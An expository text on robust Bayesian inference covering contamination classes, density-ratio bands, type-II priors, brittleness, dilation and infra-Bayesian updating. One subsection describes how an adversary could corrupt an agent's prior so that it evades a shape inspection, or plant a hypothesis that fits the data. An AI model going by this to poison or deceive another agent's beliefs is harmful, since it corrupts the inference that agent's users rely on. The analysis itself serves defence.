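Experts can fairly easily supply the probability of an interval, as they do when they give a median. A quantile class contains every prior that agrees with a list of such probabilities. The class is convenient for elicitation, but Pericchi warns that it admits "very wild priors", because the mass in each interval can gather at one point.

Ruggeri gives an example from Berger and Anthony O'Hagan's work on quantile classes. The expert's answers match a normal prior with variance 2 on six intervals divided at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the measurement is 1.5. The normal prior gives the interval from 0 to 1 a posterior probability of 0.39, while priors that agree with it on all six intervals give probabilities from 0.21 to 0.60. If the priors must also have a single peak, the range shrinks to 0.32 to 0.45.

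Adding more quantiles may not narrow the posterior bounds. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) reports that when a finite number of conditions defines the class of priors, the posterior bounds are, under general conditions, as wide as possible. A contamination class is partly protected from this because every member keeps a share 1 − ε of the base prior.

Moreno and colleagues combined the two ideas by fixing the quantiles of q while keeping the base prior's share. They also argued that people are usually less sure of the tails of a prior than of its middle, so ε should depend on θ:

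π(θ) = (1 − ε(θ))π0(θ) + ε(θ)q(θ).

Moreno and colleagues proved that ε(θ) must be constant on each interval whose probability is fixed. Suppose that π0 and q both give an interval probability α. If ε is constant on the interval, the mixture also gives it (1 − ε)α + εα = α. If ε varies within the interval, the mixture's probability for it depends on whether q is concentrated where ε is large or where it is small. If no intervals are fixed, q is arbitrary and ε must be the same everywhere. With fixed intervals, Moreno and colleagues suggest increasing ε from 0.1 in the middle to 0.4 in the tails.

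Their example again uses a normal base prior with variance 2, divided into the middle half and the two outer quarters, to test the hypothesis that θ is at most 0. At x = 1, the range of posterior probabilities is 0.14 wide when ε = 0.2 in every interval. It narrows to 0.09 when ε = 0 in the middle and 0.5 in the tails, even though this allows much more contamination in the tails.

The reason is that the middle interval contains the boundary at 0. Contaminating only the middle interval produces a range of 0.14 at x = 1, the same to two decimals as contaminating all three, while contaminating each outer interval alone produces 0.01 and 0.02. Asking the expert for more quantiles in the tails would therefore leave the range at 0.14. Asking one further question, about the probability that θ lies between −0.954 and 0, would reduce it to 0.08 if the answer agreed with the base prior. An analyst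 can use such calculations to decide what to ask next. However, setting ε to zero in the middle interval helps only if the base prior deserves that much trust there.

These examples all have a single unknown. With several unknowns, it is less clear what a single peak or a symmetric shape should mean. Bose (1994), in *Bayesian Robustness with Mixture Classes of Priors*, extends the stack of rectangles to more dimensions by building priors as averages of uniform distributions over regions of various shapes.

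### Density-ratio bands

Limiting the density itself also excludes spikes. DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, take a lower function L and an upper function U and admit every prior whose density lies between them. The densities need not integrate to 1, because Bayes' rule rescales them.

If L = π0 and U = kπ0, any prior in the band can change the odds of an event by a factor of at most k in either direction. With k = 2, the physician's 1 percent becomes a range from about 0.5 to 2 percent, whereas contamination with ε = 0.1 gave 0.9 to 10.9 percent. This band can halve the probability of a rare event, which contamination can do only with a large ε, but the band can't raise that probability tenfold.

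Updating is also simple. Observing x multiplies L and U by the same likelihood, so the posteriors lie in a band with the same ratio k. An interval with a base posterior probability of 95 percent has odds of 19 to 1, and with k = 2 the odds can only vary between 9.5 and 38 to 1. The probability therefore stays between 0.90 and 0.97, whatever the value of x.

The drawback of this stability, as Lavine points out, is that a band running from a fixed fraction of π0 to a fixed multiple of it contains only priors with the same type of tail as π0. In the normal example with x = 10 and k = 2, the posterior mean can range only from 6.44 to 6.89, whereas the Cauchy prior with matching quartiles gave 9.80. An analyst who used the band would see a narrow range and might conclude that the prior hardly mattered, even though every prior in the band shares the tail assumption that has failed.

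Lavine's remedy is to give L thinner tails than π0 and U fatter ones. Pericchi considers L and U very difficult to assess, but mentions a proposal to use an elicited prior for L and a flat or other default prior for U, with the two touching at L's highest point. The class then allows more error further from the peak, much as Moreno and colleagues do with ε.

If the priors in a band must have total mass 1, the band is a kind of contamination class. Every prior in it is L plus some additional mass. The mass missing from L corresponds to ε, and U limits how q can distribute it. With L = (1 − ε)π0 and no upper limit, the band is the arbitrary contamination class.

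Bands are practical in large models because an analyst can compute the bounds from existing posterior samples. Geweke and Petrella (1995) did this for two economic models in *Prior Density Ratio Class Robustness in Econometrics*. They found that the usual large-sample approximation to the bounds was poor when the posterior was skewed, and that the odds between competing models varied substantially within the band.

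### Letting the data choose the contamination

A range doesn't tell the analyst which prior to use. Most of Berger and Berliner's paper is about choosing one prior from Γ after seeing the data. They choose the prior with the highest marginal likelihood, the one that gives the observed data the highest probability. They call it the type-II maximum likelihood prior because ordinary maximum likelihood chooses among values of θ in the same way.

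The base prior's part of m(x|π) is fixed, so the choice comes down to finding the q that maximises m(x|q). If q can be anything, it puts all its mass on the value of θ that fits best. In the normal example this is the measurement itself, where the likelihood is 0.399. The contamination's posterior weight λ is then as large as any q can make it:

λ = 0.0399 / [0.9m(x|π0) + 0.0399].

At x = 3 this is 0.0399 / (0.0463 + 0.0399), or 0.46. The posterior mean is 0.54 × 2 + 0.46 × 3 = 2.46. If q must be symmetric with a single peak at zero, the best choice is a uniform distribution whose width depends on x. The two versions give these posterior means:

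| Measurement x | Base prior alone | Any q | Symmetric single-peaked q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.14 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 5.97 | 5.72 |

When the measurement is unsurprising, the estimate stays close to the one the base prior gives. At x = 6, arbitrary contamination has 99 percent of the posterior weight, and the analyst has in effect dropped the base prior and adopted the measurement as the estimate. Sinha and Jayaraman (2010), in *Robustness of Bayes decisions for normal and lognormal distributions under hierarchical priors*, describe this as a method that naturally selects a prior with a large tail. It gives roughly the same result as a Cauchy prior, without anyone having to propose one beforehand.

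The symmetric version lowers the estimate at x = 1. When a measurement is within one standard deviation of zero, the symmetric q that makes it most probable puts its mass at zero, or as close to zero as symmetry allows. This concentrates the prior more tightly around zero.

A type-II prior is in some ways an odd description of what the analyst believes. With arbitrary q at x = 3, it leads to a posterior probability of 46 percent that θ is exactly 3. The analyst has also used the measurement twice, to choose the prior and then to update it, so the spread of the posterior can understate the uncertainty. The estimate is probably more useful than the distribution around it. Requiring the whole prior to keep its single peak avoids the spike at 3, and Sivaganesan notes that the type-II prior in that class has the same form as the extreme priors, with one level shelf.

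Sometimes the choice hardly matters. Sinha and Jayaraman estimated the overall mean of twenty groups whose averages ran from about 100 to 130, using a base prior for that mean centred on 50. Increasing ε from 0 to 0.9 moved the estimate only from 115.60 to 115.65, because twenty groups were enough to determine the mean almost regardless of the prior.

### When the contamination is deliberate

An adversary doesn't have to respect a shape restriction, so a narrow posterior range computed over single-peaked priors doesn't protect an agent whose prior has a spike.

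A shape restriction can still help if the agent can check it. Suppose an agent has good grounds to think that its clean prior had a single peak at zero. If it finds a spike at 3.60 in its held prior, it has reason to suspect corruption. An adversary who expects this inspection could instead spread the same tenth of the mass over the shelf from 2.48 to 4.97, which keeps the single peak intact. At x = 3 the shelf lowers the posterior probability of C from 0.95 to 0.79, whereas the spike lowers it to 0.55. The inspection therefore limits the damage, though it does not reveal the corruption. It also requires hypotheses that lie along a line, so it cannot help the physician, whose prior covers only two hypotheses, ill and healthy, and has no shape to inspect.

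Letting ε vary over θ could make matters worse if an adversary chooses the contamination. Moreno and colleagues advise trusting the base prior most in its middle, which is where contamination caused most of the movement in their example. This is sensible when the concern is a person's uncertain judgement of the tails, but an adversary would contaminate the middle.

The type-II method has a more direct weakness, because it selects a contamination purely for how well it fits the data. An adversary who can predict or influence the measurement can plant a hypothesis that fits it perfectly. Two hypotheses can also give the data the same probability but disagree about something nobody has measured, so a planted hypothesis can copy the correct predictions and add a false claim. At x = 3, a contamination built to match the measurement would go from 10 percent of the prior to 46 percent of the posterior.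 Restricting the method to symmetric, single-peaked q would hold the contamination's weight to 19 percent, but an agent can't impose that restriction if the prior it holds already includes the planted hypothesis.

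## What more data does to the bounds

So far the normal example has involved a single measurement. More data usually reduce the influence of an ordinary prior, but they reduce the effect of contamination only for some questions. As measurements accumulate, the lower posterior probability of any fixed neighbourhood of the true value tends to 1, but that of the usual 95 percent interval, which shrinks as the sample grows, tends to 0.

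### Fixed neighbourhoods and shrinking intervals

Let x̄ be the average of n independent readings of θ, each with normal error of variance 1. The average has variance 1/n, so the likelihood of θ is √n φ(√n(x̄ − θ)), where φ is the standard normal density. As n grows, this curve gets taller and narrower, while the marginal likelihood under the base prior approaches π0(x̄), the height of the base prior at x̄. That height is 0.22 when x̄ = 1.

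Huber's lower bound for a set C equals (1 − λ)P0(C|x), where λ is the posterior weight of a spike at the most likely point outside C. Suppose C contains every value within a fixed distance d of the truth. The likelihood outside C is at most about √n φ(d√n), which falls exponentially with n, while the marginal likelihood stays near a positive number. So λ tends to 0 and P0(C|x) tends to 1, which means the lower bound tends to 1 despite the contamination. This result requires π0 to have positive density around the truth.

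The ends of the 95 percent interval stay about 1.96/√n from the average, so they move inwards as fast as the likelihood narrows. The likelihood there is √n φ(1.96), or 0.058√n, and it grows without limit. The odds in favour of a spike just outside the interval are therefore

λ/(1 − λ) ≈ [ε/(1 − ε)] × 0.058√n / π0(x̄).

The base prior spreads its mass over many values, and only the part within roughly 1/√n of the average still fits the data. A spike at a value that fits keeps all its mass there. For an average of 1 and ε = 0.1, the bounds are:

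| Readings n | Half-width of 95% interval | Range of its posterior probability | Range of posterior mean | Lower probability that θ is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.58 to 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.84 to 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.06 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.71 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.06 | above 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.24 to 1.00 | 0.985 to 1.015 | above 0.999 |
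| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.03 to 1.00 | 0.998 to 1.002 | above 0.999 |

As data accumulate, the posteriors from the priors in the class differ only over very small distances. At n = 10,000, the worst prior gives 75 percent posterior probability to the value 1.0195, just outside the interval. An analyst who only needs to know θ to within 0.05 can ignore this, because every prior in the class gives that range a posterior probability above 0.999. The range of the posterior mean also narrows, but more slowly than the posterior standard deviation. It is about a third of a standard deviation wide at n = 1 and almost three standard deviations wide at n = 10,000.

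The worst prior also changes with the sample size. If the average is still 1 after 100,000 readings, the spike at 1.0195 has less than a millionth of the posterior probability, and the bound comes from a spike closer to 1. Any single prior with its spike away from the truth eventually gives the 95 percent interval nearly its nominal probability. The lower bound still tends to 0 because at every n the class contains some prior under which the interval has not yet reached that probability.

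Reducing ε only delays the decline. The worst spike reaches half of the posterior probability after about 1,100 readings with ε = 0.1, and after about 140,000 with ε = 0.01.

Likelihood regions no longer help much, since in a large sample they nearly coincide with the central interval. Raising the lower bound requires a longer interval. At n = 10,000, doubling the interval to 1 ± 0.039 reduces the likelihood at its ends from 15 percent of the peak to about 0.05 percent and raises the lower bound from 0.24 to 0.99. To keep the lower bound at 0.95, the interval must be 1.8 times the standard length at n = 10,000 and only 2.1 times at a million.

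### Very large classes and frequentist guarantees

A frequentist guarantee limits how often a method misleads in repeated use, whatever the true value is. Bayesian intervals don't generally have one. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, proved that contaminating the prior can provide this guarantee if ε is slightly more than one half.

The proof is short and starts from Huber's upper bound on the posterior probability of a single value θ. If this upper probability is α or less, rearranging the bound gives

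f(x|θ) ≤ [(1 − ε)/ε] × [α/(1 − α)] × m(x|π0).

If we add up both sides over all the data sets for which this happens, the left side becomes the chance of getting such data when θ is the true value. On the right, the marginal likelihoods add up to at most 1. So the chance that the data make the true value look this implausible is at most [(1 − ε)/ε] × [α/(1 − α)]. With ε = 10/19, or about 0.53, the first factor is 0.9, and the product is no more than α for every α up to 0.1.

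The result holds for any base prior and any model of the data. It also holds under any rule for when to stop taking readings, because the upper probability depends only on the likelihood of the data obtained. An ε of 0.1 gives a weaker guarantee, since the first factor is 9. To keep the chance of wrongly rejecting the true value below 5 percent, an analyst would have to wait to reject a value until its upper probability fell to about half a percent.

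Walley shows how wide the bounds can be with few data, using marbles drawn from a bag, each replaced before the next draw. The first five are not red and the sixth is. The hypothesis is that the chance of drawing red is at least one half. If the experimenter had planned six draws, the p-value, a standard frequentist measure of evidence against a hypothesis, is 0.109. If the plan was to draw until a red marble appeared, the same draws give 0.031. A uniform prior gives the hypothesis a posterior probability of 1/16. The contamination class built around that prior with ε = 10/19 gives a range from 0.015 to 0.458, which rules out very little. One red marble in twelve draws would lower the upper bound to 0.042.

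The same caution makes intervals longer. In the normal example at n = 10,000, Walley's 95 percent confidence interval is 1 ± 0.040, about twice the standard length. Its length shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), while the standard interval's shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the ratio of the two lengths keeps growing. In a yes-or-no experiment with a success rate of 0.3, the ratio is 1.8 at a thousand trials and 2.7 at ten billion. Walley thinks the difference has no practical importance, because both intervals are very short by then.

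Walley does not regard the priors in this class as plausible opinions. When ε is above one half, each individual value of θ starts with an upper probability above one half, so the class represents something close to ignorance. When there are only a few hypotheses, a much smaller ε is enough, such as 1/19 for two hypotheses that are equally probable under the base prior.

### Sensitivity measures that grow with the sample

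Computing the full posterior range can take too long in a model with many unknowns. Analysts may instead measure local sensitivity, which is how fast the posterior changes when they add a very small contamination to the prior. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, divided the total variation distance between the original and contaminated posteriors by the distance between the two priors and let ε shrink to zero. For the worst possible contamination, this ratio equals the highest likelihood of any hypothesis divided by m(x|π0), the same quantity that Al-Labadi and Evans used. In the normal example, the ratio grows from 2 at n = 1 to 18 at n = 100 and 182 at n = 10,000.

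With k unknowns the ratio grows like n^(k/2), so Bayesian inference seems to become more sensitive to the prior as data accumulate. Gustafson and Wasserman proved that excluding spikes doesn't prevent this. The ratio grows at the same rate within a density-ratio band around π0, however narrow the band. Raising the prior density by a few percent in a tiny region around the best-fitting value hardly changes the prior, because the region had almost no probability to begin with. The posterior has much more probability there, so it changes more, and the ratio of the two changes approaches the ratio of posterior to prior density.

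Even if the sensitivity measure diverges, the posterior range need not be wide, because the ratio can be enormous when both changes are tiny. In a density-ratio band, for example, posterior odds can move only by the band's fixed factor, whatever the sample size.

Gustafson and Wasserman looked for perturbations that give a more useful measure of sensitivity. If the contamination must be a normal distribution with the same variance as the base prior, sensitivity falls like 1/√n. They preferred to combine the two priors geometrically, by multiplying powers of their densities. When both priors are normal, this shifts or stretches the base prior without adding a separate bump. The resulting measure falls like 1/n and still rises when the data conflict with the prior. For a standard normal base prior and a hundred readings, the measure is 0.010 when the readings average 0 and 0.313 when they average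 4.

Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, worked out how restrictive the class has to be. Gustafson perturbs the prior density π0 by adding a function u, and measures the size of the perturbation by averaging (u/π0)^p under π0 and taking the pth root. If p = 1, the size is the amount of added mass, which gives the contamination class. If p is infinite, it is the largest value of u/π0, which gives the density-ratio band. Between these extremes, a larger p penalises concentrated mass more heavily. For example, mass w spread in proportion to π0 over a region with probability c under π0 has size w when p = 1 and w/√c when p = 2.

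For a perturbation of given size, the largest effect on a posterior expectation changes with n in proportion to

n^(−(1 − k/p)/2).

It vanishes only if p is greater than k, the number of unknowns. A model with ten unknowns needs p above 10, which penalises concentrated mass very heavily. This is the remedy of using poorer classes in higher dimensions. An infinite p would work for every k, but in large samples the measure would no longer reflect conflict between the data and the prior. Gustafson favours p = 2 for a single unknown.

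With one unknown and p = 1, the formula gives a sensitivity that doesn't depend on n. By this formula, contamination with ε = 0.1 can raise the posterior mean in the normal example by about 0.12 at every large sample size, but the exact maximum rise is 0.06 at n = 100 and 0.015 at n = 10,000. Gustafson acknowledges that the local approximation is poor here, since the actual range shrinks to zero as n increases.

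Choosing a class of priors because its sensitivity falls as n grows is risky. Gustafson and Wasserman warn that a class that is too small may understate how much the prior matters. A class's good large-sample behaviour is not evidence that the errors in a particular prior are smooth.

### Brittleness and the stability reply

In all of these results the likelihood is correct. Owhadi and Scovel, with Tim Sullivan, also perturb the model of the data, which assigns each θ a distribution of possible readings. They replace each distribution with another within a total variation distance α, and suppose that an instrument records each reading only to within a small distance δ. They prove that for any α above zero and any number of readings, a small enough δ makes the posterior range at least as wide as the full range of values possible under the base prior. They call this brittleness.

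In a simplified example from their proof, a single reading between 0 and 1 is recorded as 0.5. The parameter θ has a uniform prior, and readings tend to be near 0 when θ is near 0 and near 1 when θ is near 1. The analyst wants the mean of the distribution that produced the reading, and by symmetry the posterior estimate is 0.5. The model is then changed by multiplying the density in a narrow interval around 0.5 by 10⁻⁹ for every θ below 0.999. The interval can be so narrow that no distribution changes noticeably in total variation. But the reading lies in that interval, so it is now almost impossible unless θ is above 0.999. The odds in favour of those values are about a thousand to one, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. If the density were instead left unchanged only for the lowest values of θ, the estimate would fall to nearly 0.

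The trick depends on the reading having almost no probability to start with, as any finely recorded value of a continuous quantity does. It fails when there are only a few possible outcomes. Owhadi and Scovel give the example of a bag with 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 0.91. If the other coins really land heads 49 percent of the time, that probability is 0.93. The change is small because a perturbation of 0.01 can lower the chance of heads from 0.50 to 0.49, but not to nearly zero.

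Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, obtained a positive result by measuring perturbations differently. For a change in the prior alone,

distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors,

where both distances are total variation and Z is the base prior's marginal likelihood after rescaling the likelihood to have a maximum of 1. A bound of this kind, with a fixed multiple of the initial change, is called Lipschitz stability. For changes in the model, Sprungk proves a similar bound in which the size of the change is the average difference in log-likelihood, over θ, at the data actually observed. The gap in the example has a size of about 21 by this measure, because it divides the likelihood of the reading by a billion for nearly every θ. Two models that are almost identical for Owhadi and Scovel are therefore far apart for Sprungk,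 and both theorems can be true.

The brittleness result shows that a posterior can be unreliable even when the model's predicted distributions are nearly right in total variation. The stability result shows that, for given data, a sufficiently small change in the prior changes the posterior only slightly. But the factor in the stability bound, 2/Z, is twice the ratio in Gustafson and Wasserman's measure, so it grows with the sample size. In the normal example it is 363 at n = 10,000, so the bound is informative only when the priors are within 0.003 of each other. A contaminated prior with ε = 0.1 can be much further than that from π0.

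Sprungk argues that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. A change that is small in total variation can remove all the prior mass from a small neighbourhood of the true value, and the posterior will then settle somewhere else. Contamination can't do this, because it leaves a share 1 − ε of the base prior everywhere. In the normal example, π0 gives the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 a probability of 0.088. Some priors within a distance 0.1 of π0 give it none, so the interval's lower posterior probability over this larger set of priors is 0 at every sample size, whereas over the contamination class it tends to 1 as the sample grows.

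The retained share of π0 also prevents the kind of brittleness in the example. If the likelihood is fixed, the marginal likelihood of the data under any contaminated prior is at least 1 − ε times its value under π0. This protection is lost if the likelihood is wrong.

Owhadi and Scovel also put numbers on their result, from the previous section, about priors that satisfy a finite list of conditions. For instance, an analyst may specify how the first k moments of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 are distributed (the first moment is the mean, the second the average square, and so on). If that specification is uniform over the possible moments, the prior estimate of the mean is 0.5. After a single reading recorded to within δ, the upper bound on the estimate is at least

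1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

With one moment and δ = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives 0.99. With five moments, δ must be about 10⁻²³ to guarantee even 0.9, far finer than any instrument can measure. The formula is only a sufficient condition, so the bounds may also be wide at larger δ, but Owhadi and Scovel suggest that the effect disappears at a fixed δ once k is large enough. Sprungk's theorem doesn't contradict this result, since priors that share a few moments can be very far apart in total variation.

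Critics can object that the worst priors are tailored to the data and look absurd. Owhadi and Scovel reply that worst priors depend on the data throughout robust Bayesian analysis, as Huber's spikes do. They regard brittleness as an extreme case of dilation, in which an observation widens a range of probabilities. They also argue that brittleness arises from the ability to learn from data. In one of their examples, the upper bound on a probability is 0.5 before any data. The bound stays at 0.5 if every distribution under consideration gives the data the same probability, but then nothing can be learned. It rises to 0.8 if these probabilities may differ from a reference value by a factor of 2 either way, and to 0.99 if they may differ by a factor of 10. Even if the analyst knows the probability of each reading to within a factor of 1.01, a hundred finely recorded readings raise the bound to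 0.88, because the small errors multiply.

Another of their examples is a contaminated prior. Suppose that π0 rules out the distribution that generates the data, along with everything close to it. A second prior moves a share ε of its mass to the neighbourhood of the true distribution. However small ε is, the posterior from the second prior converges to the truth, while the posterior from π0 stays a fixed distance away. Although the two priors are almost the same in total variation, their posteriors never converge to each other, because the contamination corrects the error in π0.

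### The average error of a posterior mean

The worst case for a particular observation may be rare. Chen (2024), in *On the Robustness of Posterior Means*, averages over the data instead. A measurement X of θ has normal error with variance σ². θ follows one prior, and the analyst computes the posterior mean with another. The two priors may be completely different, as long as both have mean zero and variance at most V. Chen's bounds imply that the analyst's average squared error is at most 14V + 8σ².

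This bound is very loose. In the normal example with one reading, where V = 2 and σ² = 1, it equals 36, while an analyst who ignored the prior and reported the measurement would have an average squared error of 1. More readings reduce σ² but leave the 14V term unchanged. A term like this has to remain if the wrong prior may exclude the true value, because then no amount of data can bring the estimate to the truth.

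The bound also becomes useless when the measurements are very noisy. Chen shows that a limit independent of σ exists if the tails of the analyst's prior are thin enough that the probability of values beyond s falls at least as fast as s^(-k) for some k > 2. An earlier version of the article claimed this without the tail condition, but Chen withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The posterior mean of a mixture of priors is a weighted average of the posterior means of its parts, and the proof had treated the weights as fixed when they depend on the data, just as λ does in the contamination model.

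Chen's priors satisfy only two moment conditions, yet the posterior mean can't be arbitrarily wrong. The proof shows that for every measurement x, the posterior mean lies within √(x² + V) of x. For x = 3 and V = 2, that distance is about 3.3. The fixed normal likelihood prevents brittleness. The limit on the variance forces the prior to keep some mass at moderate values, and the likelihood gives the measurement some probability at each of them.

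## Updating a whole set of priors, and why it can widen

The posterior ranges so far all come from the generalized Bayes rule, which applies Bayes' rule to each prior in the set and takes the smallest and largest results. With a single prior, if one possible observation would raise the probability of an event A, another would lower it, but with a set of priors, every possible observation can widen the interval for A.

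### Two coins with an unknown connection

*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives a simple example. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss has probability exactly one half of landing heads, but nothing is known about how one toss affects the other. The set of priors contains every joint distribution that fits this description.

Suppose two coins each land heads half the time, and the probability t that both land heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Tails followed by heads then has probability 1/2 − t. If the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads with probability t/(1/2) = 2t. If the first lands tails, that probability is (1/2 − t)/(1/2) = 1 − 2t. Both range from 0 to 1 as t varies, so whichever way the first coin lands, seeing it widens the probability of heads on the second from exactly 1/2 to that whole range.

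This is called dilation because the interval after the observation strictly contains the interval before it, for every possible observation. This cannot happen with a single prior. When t = 1/2, the second toss always matches the first, and when t = 0, it always differs from the first. The upper bound of 1 therefore comes from t = 1/2 after heads and from t = 0 after tails.

### When dilation happens

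Seidenfeld and Wasserman published the main conditions for dilation in 1993. For a closed, convex set of priors and an observation with two outcomes, dilation requires that A and the observation be independent under at least one prior in the set. The priors that give A its lowest probability after an outcome must make A and that outcome negatively correlated, and those that give A its highest probability must make them positively correlated. Each outcome must therefore lower the probability of A under some priors in the set and raise it under others.

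These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. *Demystifying Dilation* (Pedersen and Wheeler) proposes a general characterization, but *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart) shows that it fails in some cases.

For contamination classes there is an exact condition. Suppose that the observation is whether an event B occurred, and that q may be any joint distribution of A and B. Let

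d = π0(A ∩ B) − π0(A)π0(B),

which is zero when A and B are independent under the base prior. Learning whether B occurred dilates A if and only if ε is larger than all four of these numbers:

- d / [π0(A)π0(not B)]
- d / [π0(not A)π0(B)]
- −d / [π0(A)π0(B)]
- −d / [π0(not A)π0(not B)]

The first number comes from requiring the lower bound on A's probability to fall when B occurs. The worst contamination puts all its mass where B occurs and A doesn't, which gives A a posterior probability of (1 − ε)π0(A ∩ B) / [(1 − ε)π0(B) + ε]. This is below the earlier lower bound, (1 − ε)π0(A), exactly when ε exceeds the first number. The other three numbers come from the upper bound when B occurs and from both bounds when it doesn't.

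If A and B are independent under π0, then d = 0 and any positive ε causes dilation. For example, if two coin tosses are fair and independent under π0 and ε = 0.1, the probability of heads on the second toss starts between 0.45 and 0.55. After either result of the first toss, that range widens to between 0.41 and 0.59.

Conditioning on B turns the class into another contamination class, with base prior π0(·|B) and a larger contaminating fraction,

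ε′ = ε / [(1 − ε)π0(B) + ε].

Here ε′ is 0.18. But the observation also moves the base probability of A, and if it moves far enough, the new interval no longer covers the old one. In the physician's example, if contamination can affect the relation between disease and test as well as the disease rate, a positive result changes the interval from 0.9–10.9 percent to 4.3–54.9 percent. The interval is much wider, but its lower end has risen, so this isn't dilation. The test is informative enough that ε would have to exceed 0.94 to produce dilation.

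In earlier sections, the likelihood was known and only the prior over hypotheses was contaminated. A known likelihood fixes most of the dependence between hypothesis and data. When there are only two hypotheses, a known likelihood rules out dilation, because a positive test raises the probability of disease under every prior that is not already certain. In the normal example, no bounded interval of values dilates, because a measurement far enough away leaves the interval with almost no posterior probability under any prior in the class.

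Dilation can still occur with more hypotheses. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider one yes-or-no trial with an unknown success rate, where the prior gives probability 0.1 to each of ten equal intervals and may have any shape within each. The probability that the rate is between 0.4 and 0.5 becomes 0.07 to 0.11 after a success and 0.09 to 0.13 after a failure. Only the two middle intervals dilate, and the effect shrinks as the intervals get narrower.

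Whether a set of priors dilates depends more on its shape than its size. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found that, among neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution that treat regions of equal size alike, only density-ratio bands never dilate. For example, if a band around the uniform distribution on two coin tosses allows densities to differ by up to a factor of 2, the probability of heads on the second toss ranges from 1/3 to 2/3 both before and after the first toss is observed.

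### The cost of free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single prior never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding, because it can always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway.

This argument fails when dilation occurs. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the second coin lands heads. Before the first toss, its expected profit is 10 cents under every prior in the set. After either result of the first toss, some prior gives the second coin zero probability of heads, so the expected loss under that prior is 40 cents. An agent who judges each action by its worst prior therefore buys the ticket before the first toss but refuses it afterward. If the agent foresees this, it should be willing to pay almost 10 cents to avoid seeing the first coin.

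Good's averaging fails because the worst prior after heads differs from the worst prior after tails. Under any single prior, buying whether the result is heads or tails still earns 10 cents on average. The loss therefore depends on whether the agent follows a plan made beforehand or decides again after seeing the data, a choice discussed in the next section.

### Keeping only some of the priors

Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines two ways to avoid dilation: allowing only sets of priors that don't dilate, or changing the update rule. The best-known alternative rules discard some of the priors after each observation.

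*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares them on an old puzzle. Three prisoners, Adam, Ben and Carl, are to be executed, but the authorities have chosen one at random for parole. Adam asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully says "Ben". If Carl has the parole, the guard had to say "Ben". If Adam has it, the guard could have named either Ben or Carl, and would have said "Ben" with some unknown probability δ.

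The guard says "Ben" with probability 1/3 + δ/3, and the part of this in which Adam lives is δ/3. So Adam's chance of parole is now

δ / (1 + δ).

Adam's chance was exactly 1/3 before the guard answered. Conditioning every prior, with δ ranging from 0 to 1, gives him a chance anywhere from 0 to 1/2. If the guard had said "Carl", the same argument with 1 − δ in place of δ would give the same range. This is dilation, because the range widens whichever name the guard gives.

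Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability. The guard was most likely to say "Ben" if δ = 1, which makes Adam's chance of living 1/2. For this kind of set, Dempster's rule gives the same result. It divides the upper probability of "Adam lives and the guard says Ben" by the upper probability of "the guard says Ben", which gives (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The geometric rule keeps only the priors that gave the observation the lowest probability. Here that means δ = 0, which makes Adam's chance 0.

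*On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* (Augustin and Schollmeyer, 2021) discusses a compromise that keeps every prior whose probability for the observation was at least α times the highest in the set. With α = 0.75, the priors with δ of at least one half remain.

| Update rule | δ kept after "Ben" | Adam's chance after "Ben" | Adam's chance after "Carl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
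| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise, α = 0.75 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/3 to 1/2 |

Augustin and Schollmeyer connect maximum-likelihood updating with the type-II method, which Berger and Berliner used to choose a contamination. Maximum-likelihood updating therefore has the same weakness against a planted hypothesis that fits the data. The geometric rule does the opposite and keeps the contaminations that make the data least probable. In the normal example, these lie far from the measurement and have almost no posterior weight, so the analyst ends up with the base posterior, as if there had been no doubt about the prior.

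### Remembering the branches that didn't occur

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents whose environment is too complex to model exactly, for instance because it contains the agent itself. Its update rule discards no priors. After an observation, each prior becomes a pair:

- the probabilities of the outcomes that still fit the observation, without rescaling them to add up to 1
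- a number b, the expected utility under that prior from the cases in which the agent would have observed something else

For each pair, the agent adds b to an action's expected utility over the remaining outcomes. It then chooses the action whose smallest total across all the pairs is largest. Without b, a prior that gave the observation almost no probability could become the worst case merely because so little of its expected utility was left.

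Suppose a bystander can pay $3, after the guard's answer, for a ticket worth $12 if Adam gets parole. The bystander plans to buy it whichever name the guard gives. Each answer contributes the following amounts to the expected profit, weighted by the probability of that answer:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying after "Ben" | −$1 | $2 |
| Buying after "Carl" | $2 | −$1 |
| Both | $1 | $1 |

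When the guard says "Ben", a bystander who conditions every prior and looks at the worst one refuses to buy the ticket, because it is worthless if δ = 0. For an infra-Bayesian bystander, b is the "Carl" row. Buying gives a total of $1 for every δ, while refusing leaves only b, which could be as low as −$1. So this bystander buys, as planned.

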